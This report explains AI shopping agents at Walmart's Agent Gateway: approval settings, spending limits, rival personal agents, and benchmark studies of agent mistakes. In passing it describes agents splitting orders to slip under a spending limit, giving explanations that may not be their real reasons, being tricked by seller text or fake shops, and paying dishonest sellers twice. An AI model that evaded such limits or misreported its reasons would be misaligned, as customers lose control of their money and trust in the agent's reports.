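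Poppy could also be involved, because MCP is one of the routes a Poppy file can point to. Muse looks for Poppy files, Walmart is a Poppy partner, and Muse customers sign in on Walmart's own page before they shop. Muse may be finding and entering the Gateway through Poppy. This is a guess, since MCP's own sign-in would look the same to the customer.

The strongest support for the claim comes from ChatGPT, where Walmart replaced Instant Checkout with its own app. OpenAI's system for such apps is built on MCP, so Walmart did in a sense replace ACP with something that runs on MCP. But the benefit was control of the checkout, which Walmart could also have had without MCP.

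Walmart's decision to handle approvals and payments itself may matter more than its choice of MCP. Shared protocols exist for approvals and payment tokens, but Walmart has built its own Agent Profiles and charges cards on file. A customer who sets a $50 limit at Walmart can't use that limit at Target. If both shops accepted the same signed mandate, the customer could in principle set one limit for both, although the shops would also need a way to track how much the agent had already spent.

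### One standard or several

The simplest argument for a single standard is that it requires fewer connections. Connecting 20 personal agents to 5,000 shops takes 100,000 custom links. With a shared standard, developers build one interface for each agent and each shop, or 5,020 in total. Walmart can afford custom work, and agent makers will do their share to reach its customers, but a shop with six employees has neither advantage. Without a standard, its products may not appear when an agent searches. A standard would also help payment companies look for fraud, because they could compare the same information about every agent purchase.

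A standard can be free to use and still leave someone in control. In *Sierra Personal Agent Protocol* (Neely, 2026), an Australian business adviser prefers one open standard to a dozen private ones, but expects the money to be made around it. Whoever runs discovery can influence which shops an agent finds. Whoever sets the default permissions effectively sets the rules, since most customers will accept them. A company that sees sessions at many businesses also learns about demand that no single shop can observe. Meta is in an unusually strong position because it helped write Poppy and also owns Muse, the agent that would benefit most from it. Others can copy the open-source protocol, but a copy would be of little use if Muse didn't look for it.

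A shop that uses an open protocol can also still choose which agents to admit. In the discussion below RetailWire's *Walmart Partners with Google To Pioneer Agent-Led Commerce* (2026), strategy consultant Mohamed Amer argued that requiring developers to apply for access to Walmart's product data created "walled gardens accessible only to approved platforms". The Gateway's invitation-only beta still fits that description ten months later, even if the connection behind it uses an open standard. Shops have reason to screen agents that can place orders, but less reason to screen agents that only read prices.

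One argument for supporting several standards is that little is known yet about agent shopping. In the same RetailWire discussion, Scott Benedict advised retailers to work with several partners and avoid committing to one too early. Walmart's brief use of Instant Checkout supports this advice, because a retailer that had built everything around it would have had to start again within months.

PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) suggests that waiting for a winning protocol may be the biggest mistake a merchant could make, because there probably won't be one. This seems right if it means a single protocol for everything, since a signed payment record and a product search have little in common. It is less convincing for any one job, because a shop gains little from having to read two formats for the same permission. PACT's move into Poppy's working group suggests that the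 companies involved see this too.

A common standard would probably help customers most with permissions. Somebody with three personal agents and accounts at ten shops could have 30 sets of permissions to manage, and would be more likely to notice a dangerous one if they all used the same words. Differences between checkouts would do less harm, because shops already sell different things in different ways. But as of 11 October, poppy.md found no mention of Google, Anthropic or Amazon among Poppy's partners. Google and Anthropic both make assistants that a Walmart customer might want to use, and if a permission standard didn't include them, that customer would have to learn at least two systems.

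## Agent Profiles: approvals, spending limits and hidden card details

A customer controls each agent through its Agent Profile, so someone who shops at Walmart with two agents has two profiles to set up.

### Creating and deleting a profile

Setup starts in the agent's app, where the agent's first use of the Gateway creates the profile. The customer then signs in to Walmart and sets the agent's permissions.

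The profile exists before the customer has chosen anything, so its default settings matter. Walmart requires approval for every purchase by default, so a customer who signs in and leaves the settings alone gets the stricter mode. With the opposite default, a customer who only wanted help finding a lamp could authorize an agent to buy one.

Separate order histories let the household with the unexpected sparkling water see whether an agent ordered it. They probably don't show why, because Walmart doesn't receive the conversation in the agent's app. To find out whether the agent misread "two bottles" as "two cases", the customer has to compare that conversation with Walmart's record.

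It is less clear how profiles work on shared accounts. AFP reported that customers register each AI assistant they use as a separate profile. If a couple shares one Walmart account and each of them links Muse from their own phone, that could mean one profile for Muse or one for each person's Muse. With only one, the history would show that Muse bought a blender but not which of them had asked for it.

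Customers can turn off an agent's permissions or delete its profile at any time. This stops new orders, but customers presumably still have to cancel any the agent has already placed, and the agent's maker may keep its own record of past purchases. Deleting the profile also doesn't change the customer's Walmart password, so anyone who has given it to the agent would need to change it separately.

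### Approving every order or setting a limit

*Walmart welcomes external AI agents* (James, 2026) reported that customers can either review each purchase themselves or let the agent buy without asking up to a certain amount. Walmart's examples of that amount were $50, $100 and $200. PYMNTS listed these amounts as if they were the available settings, but Rijo, who quoted more of Walmart's post, read them as examples.

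An approval is only useful if the customer can see what is wrong with the order. Makhana Mornings' *What exactly can your AI shopping assistant buy?* (2026) gives the example of a small online seller who asks an agent to reorder packaging. The agent finds the right size, but the cheapest offer is for 200 envelopes instead of the usual 100. The price per envelope may be lower, but the bill is higher and the order takes up more storage space. A request that showed only "Envelopes, best price" would hide the change in quantity. The article recommends showing the quantity, final charge, delivery date and any repeat deliveries together, and presenting the 200 envelopes as a changed order.

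If the agent's app displays the approval request, the customer relies on that app to describe the order correctly. Walmart could avoid this by sending the request through its own app. An email would be less secure because many personal agents can read their users' email and click on links, so Walmart would have trouble telling the customer's approval from the agent's.

Whether approving every order is safer than setting a spending limit depends on how carefully the customer reads the requests. A customer who gets ten requests a week for milk and batteries may start tapping "yes" without looking, and then miss the one for a $300 vacuum cleaner. With a $50 limit, the vacuum cleaner might be the only request that week. A low limit could work better for someone who buys many cheap things and would return a mistake. Someone for whom a wrong $40 order would cause an overdraft should probably keep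 the default of approving every order.

An order above the limit presumably goes to the customer for approval. EconoTimes reported that Walmart may also ask for confirmation of orders below the limit, so a customer who sets a $100 limit can't count on a $70 order going through while they're asleep. It is unclear what would trigger such a request, though a new delivery address or five orders in ten minutes would be sensible reasons.

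If the customer is asleep, an order that needs approval has to wait, and retailers have handled this differently for business accounts. Amazon Business holds a cart's price and quantity for seven days while it awaits approval. Under *Spend Limits*, an older help page for Walmart Business, orders expire if nobody acts on them, and the administrator has only 30 minutes to act on pickup or delivery orders that will be ready in two days. A short deadline suits groceries because stock and delivery times change quickly, but it would cancel many orders that an agent placed at night. Walmart may have chosen a different rule for Agent Profiles.

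### Why the agent never needs the card number

A customer can save a card in their Walmart account once, and after that Walmart only needs to know which account is buying, even when an agent places the order. The agent sends Walmart an order for a particular cart, and Walmart charges the card on file and returns an order number. The card number never reaches the language model or the agent maker's computers.

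Walmart probably charges the card on file, though this is an inference. According to Radar Digital's *Walmart announces Agent Gateway for shopping with AI* (2026), agents can't access card data or change saved payment methods, so a card the customer has already saved is the obvious remaining way to pay.

The ban on changing cards helps enforce the ban on seeing card numbers, because an agent would have to know a card's number to add it. It also stops an agent from replacing a credit card the customer checks every week with a debit card nobody checks. It is less clear whether an agent may choose between two saved cards. If it can't, Walmart probably charges the default card, and a customer who uses that card for work expenses may find household purchases like paper towels charged to it.

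Hiding the card number from the agent removes some serious risks. Thieves who broke into the agent maker's systems wouldn't find the number there unless it had come from somewhere other than Walmart. An agent tricked by a fake shop couldn't hand over a number it didn't have. A thief who took over the agent's connection to Walmart could spend only at Walmart, whereas a stolen card number works at thousands of shops.

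Hiding the card number still leaves ways to waste the customer's money. An agent can order the wrong printer and charge it to the customer's card. Someone who picks up the customer's unlocked phone can ask the agent to buy headphones, and if the order is below the spending limit, it may go through without another check. A thief would also want the goods sent to a different address, and Walmart's ban on changing payment methods doesn't obviously cover addresses. Requiring the customer's approval for every new address would close most of this gap.

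The customer may also have given the agent the card number another way, such as by typing it into a chat to book a hotel, and Walmart's rule can't undo that. A saved card also works only at a shop that already has it, so for an agent that buys from many unfamiliar shops, payment tokens are a better way to hide the number.

### Per order, per day or per month

Rijo pointed out that Walmart's October post did not state whether the spending limit applied per order, per day or per month. Suppose an agent with a $100 limit tries to place three orders in one month, for $60, $45 and then $90, each on a different day. A per-order or daily limit would allow all three, but a monthly limit would allow only the first.

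| The $100 limit applies to | $60 on the 3rd | $45 on the 12th | $90 on the 24th | Spent without asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each order | Goes through | Goes through | Goes through | $195 |
| Each day | Goes through | Goes through | Goes through | $195 |
| Each month | Goes through | Agent must ask | Agent must ask | $60 |

Under a monthly limit, the $45 order would bring the total to $105, so the agent has to ask for approval. It also has to ask about the $90 order, whether or not the customer approved the $45 one. A customer who approves both still spends the same $195, but will have reviewed $135 of it before the agent spent it.

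A $100 daily limit would let an agent spend up to $3,000 in a 30-day month, while a $100 monthly limit would allow only $100. A $100 per-order limit would not cap the monthly total, since the agent could place several orders a day.

A monthly limit needs further rules. If it restarts on the first of the month, an agent can spend $100 on 31 January and another $100 the next morning, which a rolling 30-day period would prevent. Walmart would also have to decide whether approved orders count toward the limit. Suppose the customer approves the $45 order and rejects the $90 one, and the agent then tries to buy $30 of dog food. If approved orders don't count, the total is $90 and the order goes through. If they do, the total is $135 and the agent has to ask the customer.

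The available evidence is mixed on whether the spending limit applies to each order or to a running total. Walmart compared the profiles to a credit card on which the account holder sets a limit and tracks use, which suggests a running total. But the example amounts of $50 to $200 seem more natural for a single order than for a month of shopping, since a family could spend $200 on groceries in a week. Walmart's launch with Muse in November included working limits, but Walmart apparently did not explain publicly what period they cover.

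Other services that delegate spending show that a spending limit is easy to state. Walmart has already offered both per-order and monthly limits through Walmart Business. Amazon Business' *Buying Policies and Approvals* describes a per-order limit, with an "all orders" setting that sends every purchase for review. Makhana Mornings mentions a service in India, announced in November 2025, that lets people authorize trusted contacts to make payments for them, with a monthly limit of up to ₹15,000.

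Having both limits would be best. With limits of $100 per order and $150 per month, the $60 and $45 orders would go through, and the agent would have to ask about the $90 order. Until Walmart explains its rule, the cautious assumption is that the limit applies to each order, which is the loosest reading. Customers can test this by setting a $50 limit and having the agent place two $30 orders on the same day. If both go through, the limit is probably per order. If the agent asks about the second, the limit may cover a day or longer, though Walmart could also be using its right to ask for extra confirmation.

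### Hard cases for a spending limit

Suppose the limit is $100 per order and the customer asks for $180 of school supplies. The agent could place two $90 orders without needing approval. It might do this with no intent to deceive, for example by trying a smaller cart to finish its task after Walmart's server returned an error such as "over the limit". Walmart's agent terms prohibit actions "beyond what the shopper intends", as Sunil reported, and splitting an order to avoid approval would probably break that rule. But some split orders are innocent, such as when the customer remembers the glue an hour later. A limit on total spending over a day or a month handles both cases without anyone having to judge the agent's reasons, although an agent could get around a daily limit by placing the second order after midnight.

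Whether an order stays within a $100 limit can depend on whether tax and tips count. With 8% tax, $92 of household goods comes to $99.36, and a $5 tip for the driver brings the total to $104.36. The simplest rule for customers would be to count everything Walmart charges to the card, because that is the number they see on their statement. Walmart displays fees before the purchase, so it should have nearly all the figures it needs at that point. It would be odd to count a tip added after delivery against the agent, because the customer chose it personally.

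The exact price of groceries sold by weight isn't known when the agent places the order. Suppose a customer sets a $100 limit and the agent places an order estimated at $99, including three pounds of chicken at $4 a pound. If the store packs 3.5 pounds, the bill rises to $101. Asking for approval then would delay the whole delivery over $2, so Walmart would most likely apply the limit to the estimate. It could also require agents to ask for approval whenever an estimate exceeds 95% of the limit, so that most small differences in weight wouldn't push the final bill over the limit.

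A substitution can change the price in the same way, as when the store replaces a $6 bottle of dish soap with a $9 one. It can also change the product in ways a spending limit can't prevent, such as by replacing a nut-free granola with one that contains nuts at the same price. The store chooses the replacement, though the agent might accept it on the customer's behalf. Customers with allergies would do better to refuse substitutions for foods that might contain the allergen than to rely on a spending limit.

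Subscriptions are harder because one small purchase leads to later ones. A $30 monthly coffee delivery is well within a $100 limit, but it costs $360 a year. Walmart Business (2024) instructs buyers to review the address, frequency and estimated total once, when they set up a subscription. If an agent could complete that review itself for purchases under its limit, the customer might not learn about the subscription until the second delivery. Walmart would also have to decide whether each renewal counts toward a monthly limit, and whether deliveries continue after the customer deletes the agent's profile. Requiring approval for every new subscription, whatever its price, would avoid most of these problems.

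An agent can also reorder coffee each month without a subscription. Danker, Walmart's head of AI, called this "just a more sophisticated version" of subscriptions and repeat orders, Digital Commerce 360 reported. Customers can stop more easily because they have no subscription to cancel, but the agent selects the coffee again each month and could pick the wrong one.

Two agents on one account probably have separate limits, so if each may spend $100 a month, the household has allowed $200 in total. Separate profiles could also lead to duplicate orders. If two agents notice that the detergent is running low, both may order it, because Walmart doesn't give agents the customer's broader shopping history and one may not see that the other has already bought some. A single limit for the whole account would cap total spending but wouldn't prevent duplicate orders. To help prevent them, Walmart could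 warn an agent that someone on the account recently bought the same product, though this would reveal a little of the history that Walmart wants to protect.

### The comparison with an added cardholder

Walmart likened creating a profile to "adding someone as a cardholder on your credit card", according to Rijo. In both cases, the account holder shares access but keeps the account, can see the other party's purchases, can set a limit, can end the arrangement and gets the bill. Makhana Mornings reports that Walmart's terms treat an agent's actions as the customer's own if they stay within the permission the customer gave. The terms also call for customers to monitor their agents and promptly report any that seem to go too far.

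An agent with a Walmart profile can use the customer's card only at Walmart and never sees the card number. By contrast, a daughter with a card on her parents' account can read the number and use the card elsewhere, such as at a petrol station.

The comparison works less well for what the limit means. Parents who give their daughter $100 a month usually let her decide what to buy, so any purchase under $100 is allowed. An agent is supposed to buy what the customer asked for, so if it orders a $70 speaker instead of a phone charger, the order is wrong even though it is under the limit. Customers who think of the agent as a cardholder may treat the limit as their only instruction, when it only determines which mistakes they hear about in advance.

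The daughter can also explain a strange purchase, and she will probably be more careful after an argument about it. An agent can give an explanation too, but it may not be the real reason for the purchase, and the agent may repeat the mistake next week unless the customer changes its instructions. The agent can also place far more orders in an hour than she could.

Walmart also has different incentives from a bank when it enforces a limit. A bank that lets an added cardholder overspend risks not getting its money back, while Walmart earns money on the sales that a strict limit would prevent. Walmart still has reasons to enforce limits well, since returns are expensive and angry customers may stop using agents. But it has less reason than a bank to choose a monthly limit over a per-order one.

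An employee who orders supplies through Walmart Business is a closer match. The employee buys from one retailer on the employer's behalf and needs approval above a set amount. The employer is also told whether that amount applies to each order or to the month's total.

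## Claude Duet and the other personal agents that could shop at Walmart

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released a preview of a personal agent called Claude Duet on 21 October 2026, the day Walmart announced the Gateway. Duet is a general work agent that can also buy things online with the user's approval. AFP covered both announcements in one story and wrote in the headline that Walmart was launching shopping tools for agents "as Anthropic launches its own", which made Duet sound like a shopping agent. The only connections between Duet and the Gateway in the sources are the shared date and Anthropic's authorship of MCP.

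### What Anthropic released

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Duet* (2026) announced Duet as a research preview, an early version for a limited group of users. US subscribers to Claude's Pro and Max plans can join a waitlist. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s Claude Duet Requires Approval for Sensitive Actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic was sending invitations in waves and had given no date for a wider release. Ten days after the announcement, Bonifacic's *How to use Claude Duet when it rolls out to you* (2026) still told readers to join the waitlist first. Duet costs subscribers nothing extra, but its work counts against their normal Claude allowance.

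Anthropic built Duet for professionals and small business owners. Each morning it sends a short brief on the most important items in the user's apps, and during the day it can schedule meetings, prepare sales forecasts or build a web app. If a bakery owner connects their email, calendar and accounting software, Duet might point out that a café hasn't paid last month's invoice, draft a reminder, and order more cake boxes. Duet could do nearly all of this without being able to buy anything, whereas a shopping agent that couldn't buy could only recommend products.

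*Claude Duet is Anthropic's answer to Meta Muse and OpenAI Dots* (Bonifacic, 2026) makes a fairer comparison in its headline, since all three are personal agents that work across a user's apps. Duet's ability to buy doesn't extend to every Claude product. Anthropic's *Claude for Chrome permissions guide* lists purchases among the things its browser extension can't do.

### How Duet works

Duet has its own browser and runs on a virtual machine, a simulated computer in a data center, so it keeps working after the user closes the app or turns off their phone. It links to other apps through ready-made connectors. EconoTimes reported that Duet can use more than 6,000 connectors and plugins, including ones for Gmail, QuickBooks and Shopify.

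Duet checks the connected accounts at intervals, so an urgent message can go unnoticed until the next check. A shopper could miss a two-hour sale for the same reason.

According to Anthropic, Duet never directly sees passwords or sign-in tokens. In such designs, a separate program typically holds the credential and adds it to each request after the model has written it. Someone who tricks the model into revealing its secrets then gets nothing useful. The model can still use the access, much as an agent at Walmart can spend money without seeing the card number.

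A separate program, called a classifier, approves or blocks each action Duet tries to take, to catch steps the user didn't ask for. Some actions also need the user's consent, including sending a message, making a payment, signing a document and deleting content. For these, Duet has to show the user what it plans to do and wait for an answer. Anthropic bars Duet from trading securities or moving money between accounts, even if the user agrees.

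So Duet could read a supplier's price list with only the classifier's approval, but it would need the owner's consent to buy the cake boxes. It is unclear whether Duet could pay the supplier's invoice by bank transfer. Duet can make payments with consent, but this one could also count as a transfer between accounts, which Duet is not allowed to make even with consent.

Users can't yet watch Duet's browser or take control of it, so when it buys something on a website, they depend on its summary to learn that it chose the 10-inch boxes instead of the 8-inch ones.

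### Muse, Dots, ChatGPT and Gemini

Muse has a similar design but is aimed at consumers. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes a dedicated virtual machine with its own browser. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) explains that a separate system called Sentinel allows an action, blocks it or sends it to the user for approval. Users can limit a permission to one service, one transaction or a period of time.

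Muse is much easier to get than Duet. *Meta to launch Muse AI assistant in UK within weeks* (Ingham, 2026) reports that Muse had passed 11 million users in the United States and Canada by 9 November. Meta launched it in Britain later that month. TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop* reports that most users pay nothing, while heavier users can choose plans at $20 or $100 a month.

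Outside Walmart, Muse can pay through Link, Stripe's digital wallet. At the more than a million businesses that accept Link, Muse uses the customer's preferred payment method. Elsewhere, Stripe says, Link issues a single-use virtual card that works only for the approved purchase. Meta (2026) adds that Link's protections apply to purchases made through Muse, including free cover for lost or damaged items and a return guarantee on eligible purchases.

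At Walmart, Muse probably charges the customer's card on file instead. Walmart's agent terms leave the choice of payment method to the customer, according to the Taiwanese report *Walmart開放Muse代購，AI怎麼改變平台的競爭方式？* (林, 2026). Using a new virtual card for each order would break the ban on agents adding or changing a payment method. If Muse doesn't pay with Link, Link's protections presumably don't apply, and a customer with a broken blender has to rely on Walmart's returns policy and any protection the card provides.

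Accounts differ slightly on when Muse asks for approval. Axios reported in September that Muse would ask about sensitive actions but let lower-risk tasks proceed if the user had already authorized them, which could have included a routine grocery order. At the British launch, Meta said that every purchase needs its own approval, even when the customer has connected the store and saved a payment method, according to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026). 林 found the same rule in a Meta post of 23 November. The November rule is the better guide because it is newer and deals specifically with purchases.

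OpenAI's Dots are always-on agents that can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user has connected. OpenAI launched them in September for its more expensive plans and on 2 December opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). It is unclear whether Dots ask before every purchase.

ChatGPT and Gemini reach far more people than any of these agents, but their users still place the Walmart order themselves, so there is no separate approval to give. OpenAI and Google also offer more independent agents, ChatGPT's agent mode and Gemini Spark, which Techlicious names as competitors to Muse. A Walmart partnership with ChatGPT or Gemini doesn't automatically cover these two agents or Dots.

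The table shows the position in early December 2026.

| Product | Who can use it | How it pays | When it asks before buying | Known link with Walmart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Duet | Invited US subscribers | Unclear | Every payment | None |
| Muse | Consumers in the US, Canada and UK, mostly free | Link; probably the card on file at Walmart | Every purchase | Shops through the Gateway |
| Dots | OpenAI subscribers, from $20 a month | Accounts the user connects | Unclear | None |
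| ChatGPT | General public | Walmart's checkout | The customer places the order | Walmart's own app |
| Gemini | General public | Probably Walmart's checkout | The customer places the order | Shopping through UCP |

### Can Duet use the Gateway?

Walmart has named OpenAI, Google and Meta as partners, but only for ChatGPT, Gemini and Muse. Neither Duet nor Dots is among the products it named. AFP put Duet and Walmart in one headline, but gave Muse as its example of an agent that could shop at Walmart.

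Anthropic created MCP, but that is a weak reason to expect Duet to connect to the Gateway. If the Gateway uses MCP, Duet would need little new software to call its tools. But Walmart still decides which agents to admit, and MCP gives Duet little advantage over competitors that use it too.

Anthropic could ask to join the beta like any other agent builder, but Walmart might prefer agents with more shoppers. A few bakery owners ordering boxes through a waitlisted preview would add little to Walmart's sales, whereas Muse brought an audience of millions in time for Black Friday.

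Duet might also try to shop on Walmart's website as a browser agent, though Walmart could block it there if it broke the agent terms. If Anthropic arranges a proper connection, users will probably notice, because linking Duet would take them to a Walmart sign-in page and a profile for Duet would appear in their Walmart account.

### One order, two approval systems

An agent that shops through the Gateway must follow both its maker's approval rules and the settings in its Agent Profile. The two work separately, so when a customer relaxes one, the other still applies in full.

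Suppose a customer asks Muse for cat litter and cat food, and the total comes to $42. The customer has kept Walmart's default of approving every purchase. The order would probably go like this:

1. Muse sends the request to Walmart, which returns matching products and helps fill a cart.
2. Muse shows the customer the cart and asks for approval, as Meta requires. The customer taps "yes".
3. Muse submits the order. Walmart checks the Agent Profile, finds that this purchase needs approval, and pauses the order.
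4. The customer approves the order again, this time for Walmart.
5. Walmart charges the card and confirms the order.

With a $50 spending limit, Walmart would skip the pause in step 3, and the customer would approve the order only once. Walmart could still ask about the order if it was unsure what the customer wanted, a condition 林 found in the agent terms.

The general rule is simple. Let x be the order total, A the amount up to which the agent may buy without asking, and W the spending limit at Walmart. A system that always asks has a limit of zero. Then

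number of requests = [x > A] + [x > W],

where each bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false. This leaves out any extra confirmation that Walmart requests because it doubts the order. For Muse, A is zero, so the first bracket always equals 1. The other agents in the table below are hypothetical.

| Agent's rule | Walmart setting | $42 order | $58 order |
|---|---|---|---|
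| Muse: always ask | Approve every purchase | Twice | Twice |
| Muse: always ask | $50 limit | Once, in Muse | Twice |
| Ask above $30 | $50 limit | Once, by the agent | Twice |
| Ask above $100 | Approve every purchase | Once, for Walmart | Once, for Walmart |
| Ask above $100 | $50 limit | Never | Once, for Walmart |

A purchase can go through without the customer's approval only if both systems allow it, so the lower of the two limits determines when the customer is asked. Muse, the only agent known to use the Gateway, always asks, so a Walmart spending limit can't currently let it buy anything on its own. The limit only saves the customer from having to approve the purchase twice. The same would be true of Duet if Walmart let it use the Gateway.

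Meta could change this fairly easily, since Sentinel can already handle permissions that cover a period of time. It also has a reason to, because Axios reported that Meta executives worried about people approving requests by reflex, and two requests for the same cat litter would make that problem worse. But if a customer had raised the Walmart limit to $200 just to avoid the second request, the change would let Muse spend up to $200 without asking.

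A second request is still useful if it contains different information. Muse has the conversation, so it can point out that the cart contains scented litter when the customer asked for unscented. Walmart has the final order, with the actual quantity and total, so a request in its own app could reveal the mistake if Muse described two bags as one. Walmart's check also works independently of Muse's, so if a fault let a $300 order past Sentinel, a $50 limit would still stop it. A low limit is probably a good compromise for most Muse users, with one request for everyday orders and two for expensive ones.

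The companies could also merge the two requests. Muse could show a single screen and pass the customer's answer to Walmart, as MCP allows. The customer would tap once to give both systems approval. Walmart would have to trust Muse to report the tap accurately, and the customer would lose the independent check. It is unclear which method Walmart uses.

Because the requests are separate, a customer who taps "yes" in Muse at bedtime may think the cat litter is on its way and put the phone down. If Walmart's request arrives a minute later, the order waits all night and may expire. Muse could prevent this by reporting the order as placed only after Walmart returns an order number.

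A person who is asked to approve a purchase can also supply facts that neither company's software has. 林 describes a test in which Amanda Caswell, an editor at Tom's Guide, asked Muse to find a gift for her husband, who often works in the yard. Muse asked about her budget, listed several products and paused for her to review them. Her husband already owned some of them. Walmart might have had a record of those purchases, but its privacy rules keep a customer's shopping history from Muse, so Caswell had to notice the duplicates herself.

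## How AI shopping agents choose badly or are misled

Muse suggested gifts that Caswell's husband already owned because it lacked information about what he had. Agents also make mistakes when they have all the facts they need. An agent asked to buy a bag of regular coffee can misread the request and order decaf. It can interpret the request correctly but choose a worse bag at the same price. A seller can sway it with ordinary advertising or with text written to trick it. The agent can also add a coffee grinder that the customer didn't request. One order can combine several of these failures, but it helps to separate them because approvals and spending limits work better against some than others.

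### Misreading the request

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) tested AI shopping agents in a mock online store. The newest models almost never failed on simple requests that named a budget, a color or a brand.

Agents fail far more often when a request has many conditions. *ComboShoppingBench* (2026) tested whether agents could fill a basket within a budget and use the right coupons. GPT-5.5 did best but still failed nearly 40% of the tasks, even though it scored above 83% on each individual type of check. Agents usually met most of the conditions and missed a few, but even one miss can be serious, such as including snacks with peanuts when a parent asked for none.

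Agents also struggle when shoppers don't state all their wishes at once. On the long tasks in *EComAgentBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 found a suitable product 57.1% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 47.0% of the time. In *RealWorldShop* (2026), agents that answered single messages well did worse over a whole session, especially after the shopper changed a requirement or rejected a suggestion. For example, a customer who asks for unscented detergent and later asks for a bigger bottle may get a scented one.

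Newer models probably do better than the ones tested. The researchers also made their tasks hard on purpose, so the failure rates don't measure how often an agent would get a routine grocery order wrong.

### Choosing a worse product

Allouah and colleagues used the mock store mainly to find out what influences an agent's choice. They filled a page with eight real Amazon listings for one type of product, such as toothpaste or washing machines, in two rows of four. They gave the agent a screenshot and told it to buy something that would suit a typical person.

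Some tests had an obvious answer because the eight listings were identical except that one was slightly cheaper or had a slightly higher rating. GPT-4.1 failed to choose the cheaper one about 9% of the time. When one listing was rated 0.1 stars higher, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it 28.7% of the time. Both models made fewer mistakes when the differences were larger.

In the main experiment, the researchers shuffled the positions, varied the prices, ratings and review counts, and added labels such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick" at random. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each made between 3,700 and 4,000 choices. The researchers then estimated a score U for each product, which adds up the effects of its position, labels, price, rating and reviews, plus the appeal of the product itself. The probability that the agent chooses product j is

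P(j) = exp(U_j) / [exp(U_1) + exp(U_2) + … + exp(U_8)].

For Claude Sonnet 4, the "Overall Pick" label added 1.06 to a product's score, which multiplies its odds of selection by e^1.06 ≈ 2.9. A product with a 10% chance of selection has odds of 1 to 9, so the label raises its chance to about 24%. Multiplying the price by some factor lowers the score by 1.62 times the natural logarithm of that factor. A seller with the label could therefore charge e^(1.06/1.62) ≈ 1.92 times as much, and this agent would be just as likely to choose the product.

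The researchers assigned product positions at random, so position was unrelated to quality, but it still strongly affected what the models chose. Claude Sonnet 4 was about five times as likely to choose a product in the middle of the top row as the same product in the bottom right corner. GPT-4.1 preferred the left column. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference.

At Microsoft, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, studied agents that buy from other agents. Their larger simulated market had 100 customers and 300 businesses, which were Mexican restaurants in one version and contractors in another. An agent represented each customer and each business. A customer's agent might look for a restaurant that served flautas and had live music, then message several restaurants, receive offers and pay for one. The researchers scored each purchase as

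benefit = V × F − P,

where V is what a suitable order is worth to the customer, P is the price, and F is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. Flautas without the music therefore count as money lost.

The researchers ran each experiment five times. When the agents received only the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result. With an ordinary search, longer lists of results led to worse purchases. When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, the customers' total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. The agents also accepted the first offer 60% to 100% of the time, seldom waiting to compare it with others.

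This habit would matter most for an agent that contacts several shops and buys from whichever answers first. A Walmart search presumably returns its products together, so no seller gains by answering faster. Position in the search results had little effect on GPT-4.1 in this market but a strong effect in the mock store, so position bias seems to depend on the setting as well as the model.

These are older models, but later ones show similar biases. In a poster also titled *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues reported the same kinds of position and label effects with Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) compared human shoppers with five models over 7,000 sessions. The agents looked at more listings than people did and were less likely to skip a listing because of its low position. Position affected the final choice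 mainly when the models used little reasoning, so an agent's maker could reduce the problem by paying for more reasoning.

The order of search results can still sway newer models. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) changed only the order of documents on the first page of results, where some documents supported a wrong answer. This shifted the answers of nine of the ten models by 7.6 to 66 percentage points. The result for the tenth, Claude Fable, was unclear because of missing responses. When the models received all the evidence in full at the start, the order had no detectable effect on nine of the ten. A store might therefore help agents by sending full product details with the search results.

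A bad choice can also look like a valid order. In a test from *Agentic Commerce World* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 had to buy the highest-quality product that cost at most $140 and had a 12-month warranty. It found one for $91 with a quality score of 82 and another for $108 with a score of 96, and bought the cheaper one. The payment went through because the order broke no rule that the store could check.

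### Being swayed by a seller

In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured how much more an agent will pay because of one sentence of advertising. They gave a model two products with matching prices and ratings, such as two pairs of headphones, and added the sentence to one description. Then they raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. They ran 113,472 trials with seven models and alternated which product came first.

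With GPT-4o, the sentence "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers" was worth 12.9% of the price, or about $17 on a $130 pair of headphones. A recommendation from audio experts was worth 19.8%, while "Only a few left in stock" was worth 1.6%.

Paying more for headphones labeled as best sellers may be partly sensible, since popular headphones could well be a safer choice. It is harder to defend that GPT-4o would pay 22.3% more when a listing described the product as kept by 9 out of 10 buyers rather than returned by 1 out of 10, because the two descriptions give the same information. GPT-4o is an old model, though, and Claude Sonnet would pay only 1.8% more for the best-seller claim. The wording about returns made no difference to Llama 3.3 70B.

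*Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) tested 12 newer models against dishonest sellers. Each model was given the same 80 tasks, in which it had to buy financial data from simulated sellers with a small budget of real digital currency and then report its expenses. Some sellers quoted more than their list price, and others demanded a second payment for data the agent had already bought.

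GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon each passed 79 of the 80 tasks and made no payment errors. The other models varied widely. Across all 12 models, agents paid again in 52 of the 108 cases where a seller asked for a second payment. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine of the requests it received, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine. GPT-6 Luna passed only two of the 26 tasks designed around dishonest sellers.

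Chen and colleagues work for BlockRun, which runs the service they used to access the models, and they scored only one run of each task per model. Still, the gap between Opus and Sonnet is too large to be mostly luck. The gap matters to shoppers because the agent's maker usually picks the model and may prefer a cheaper one.

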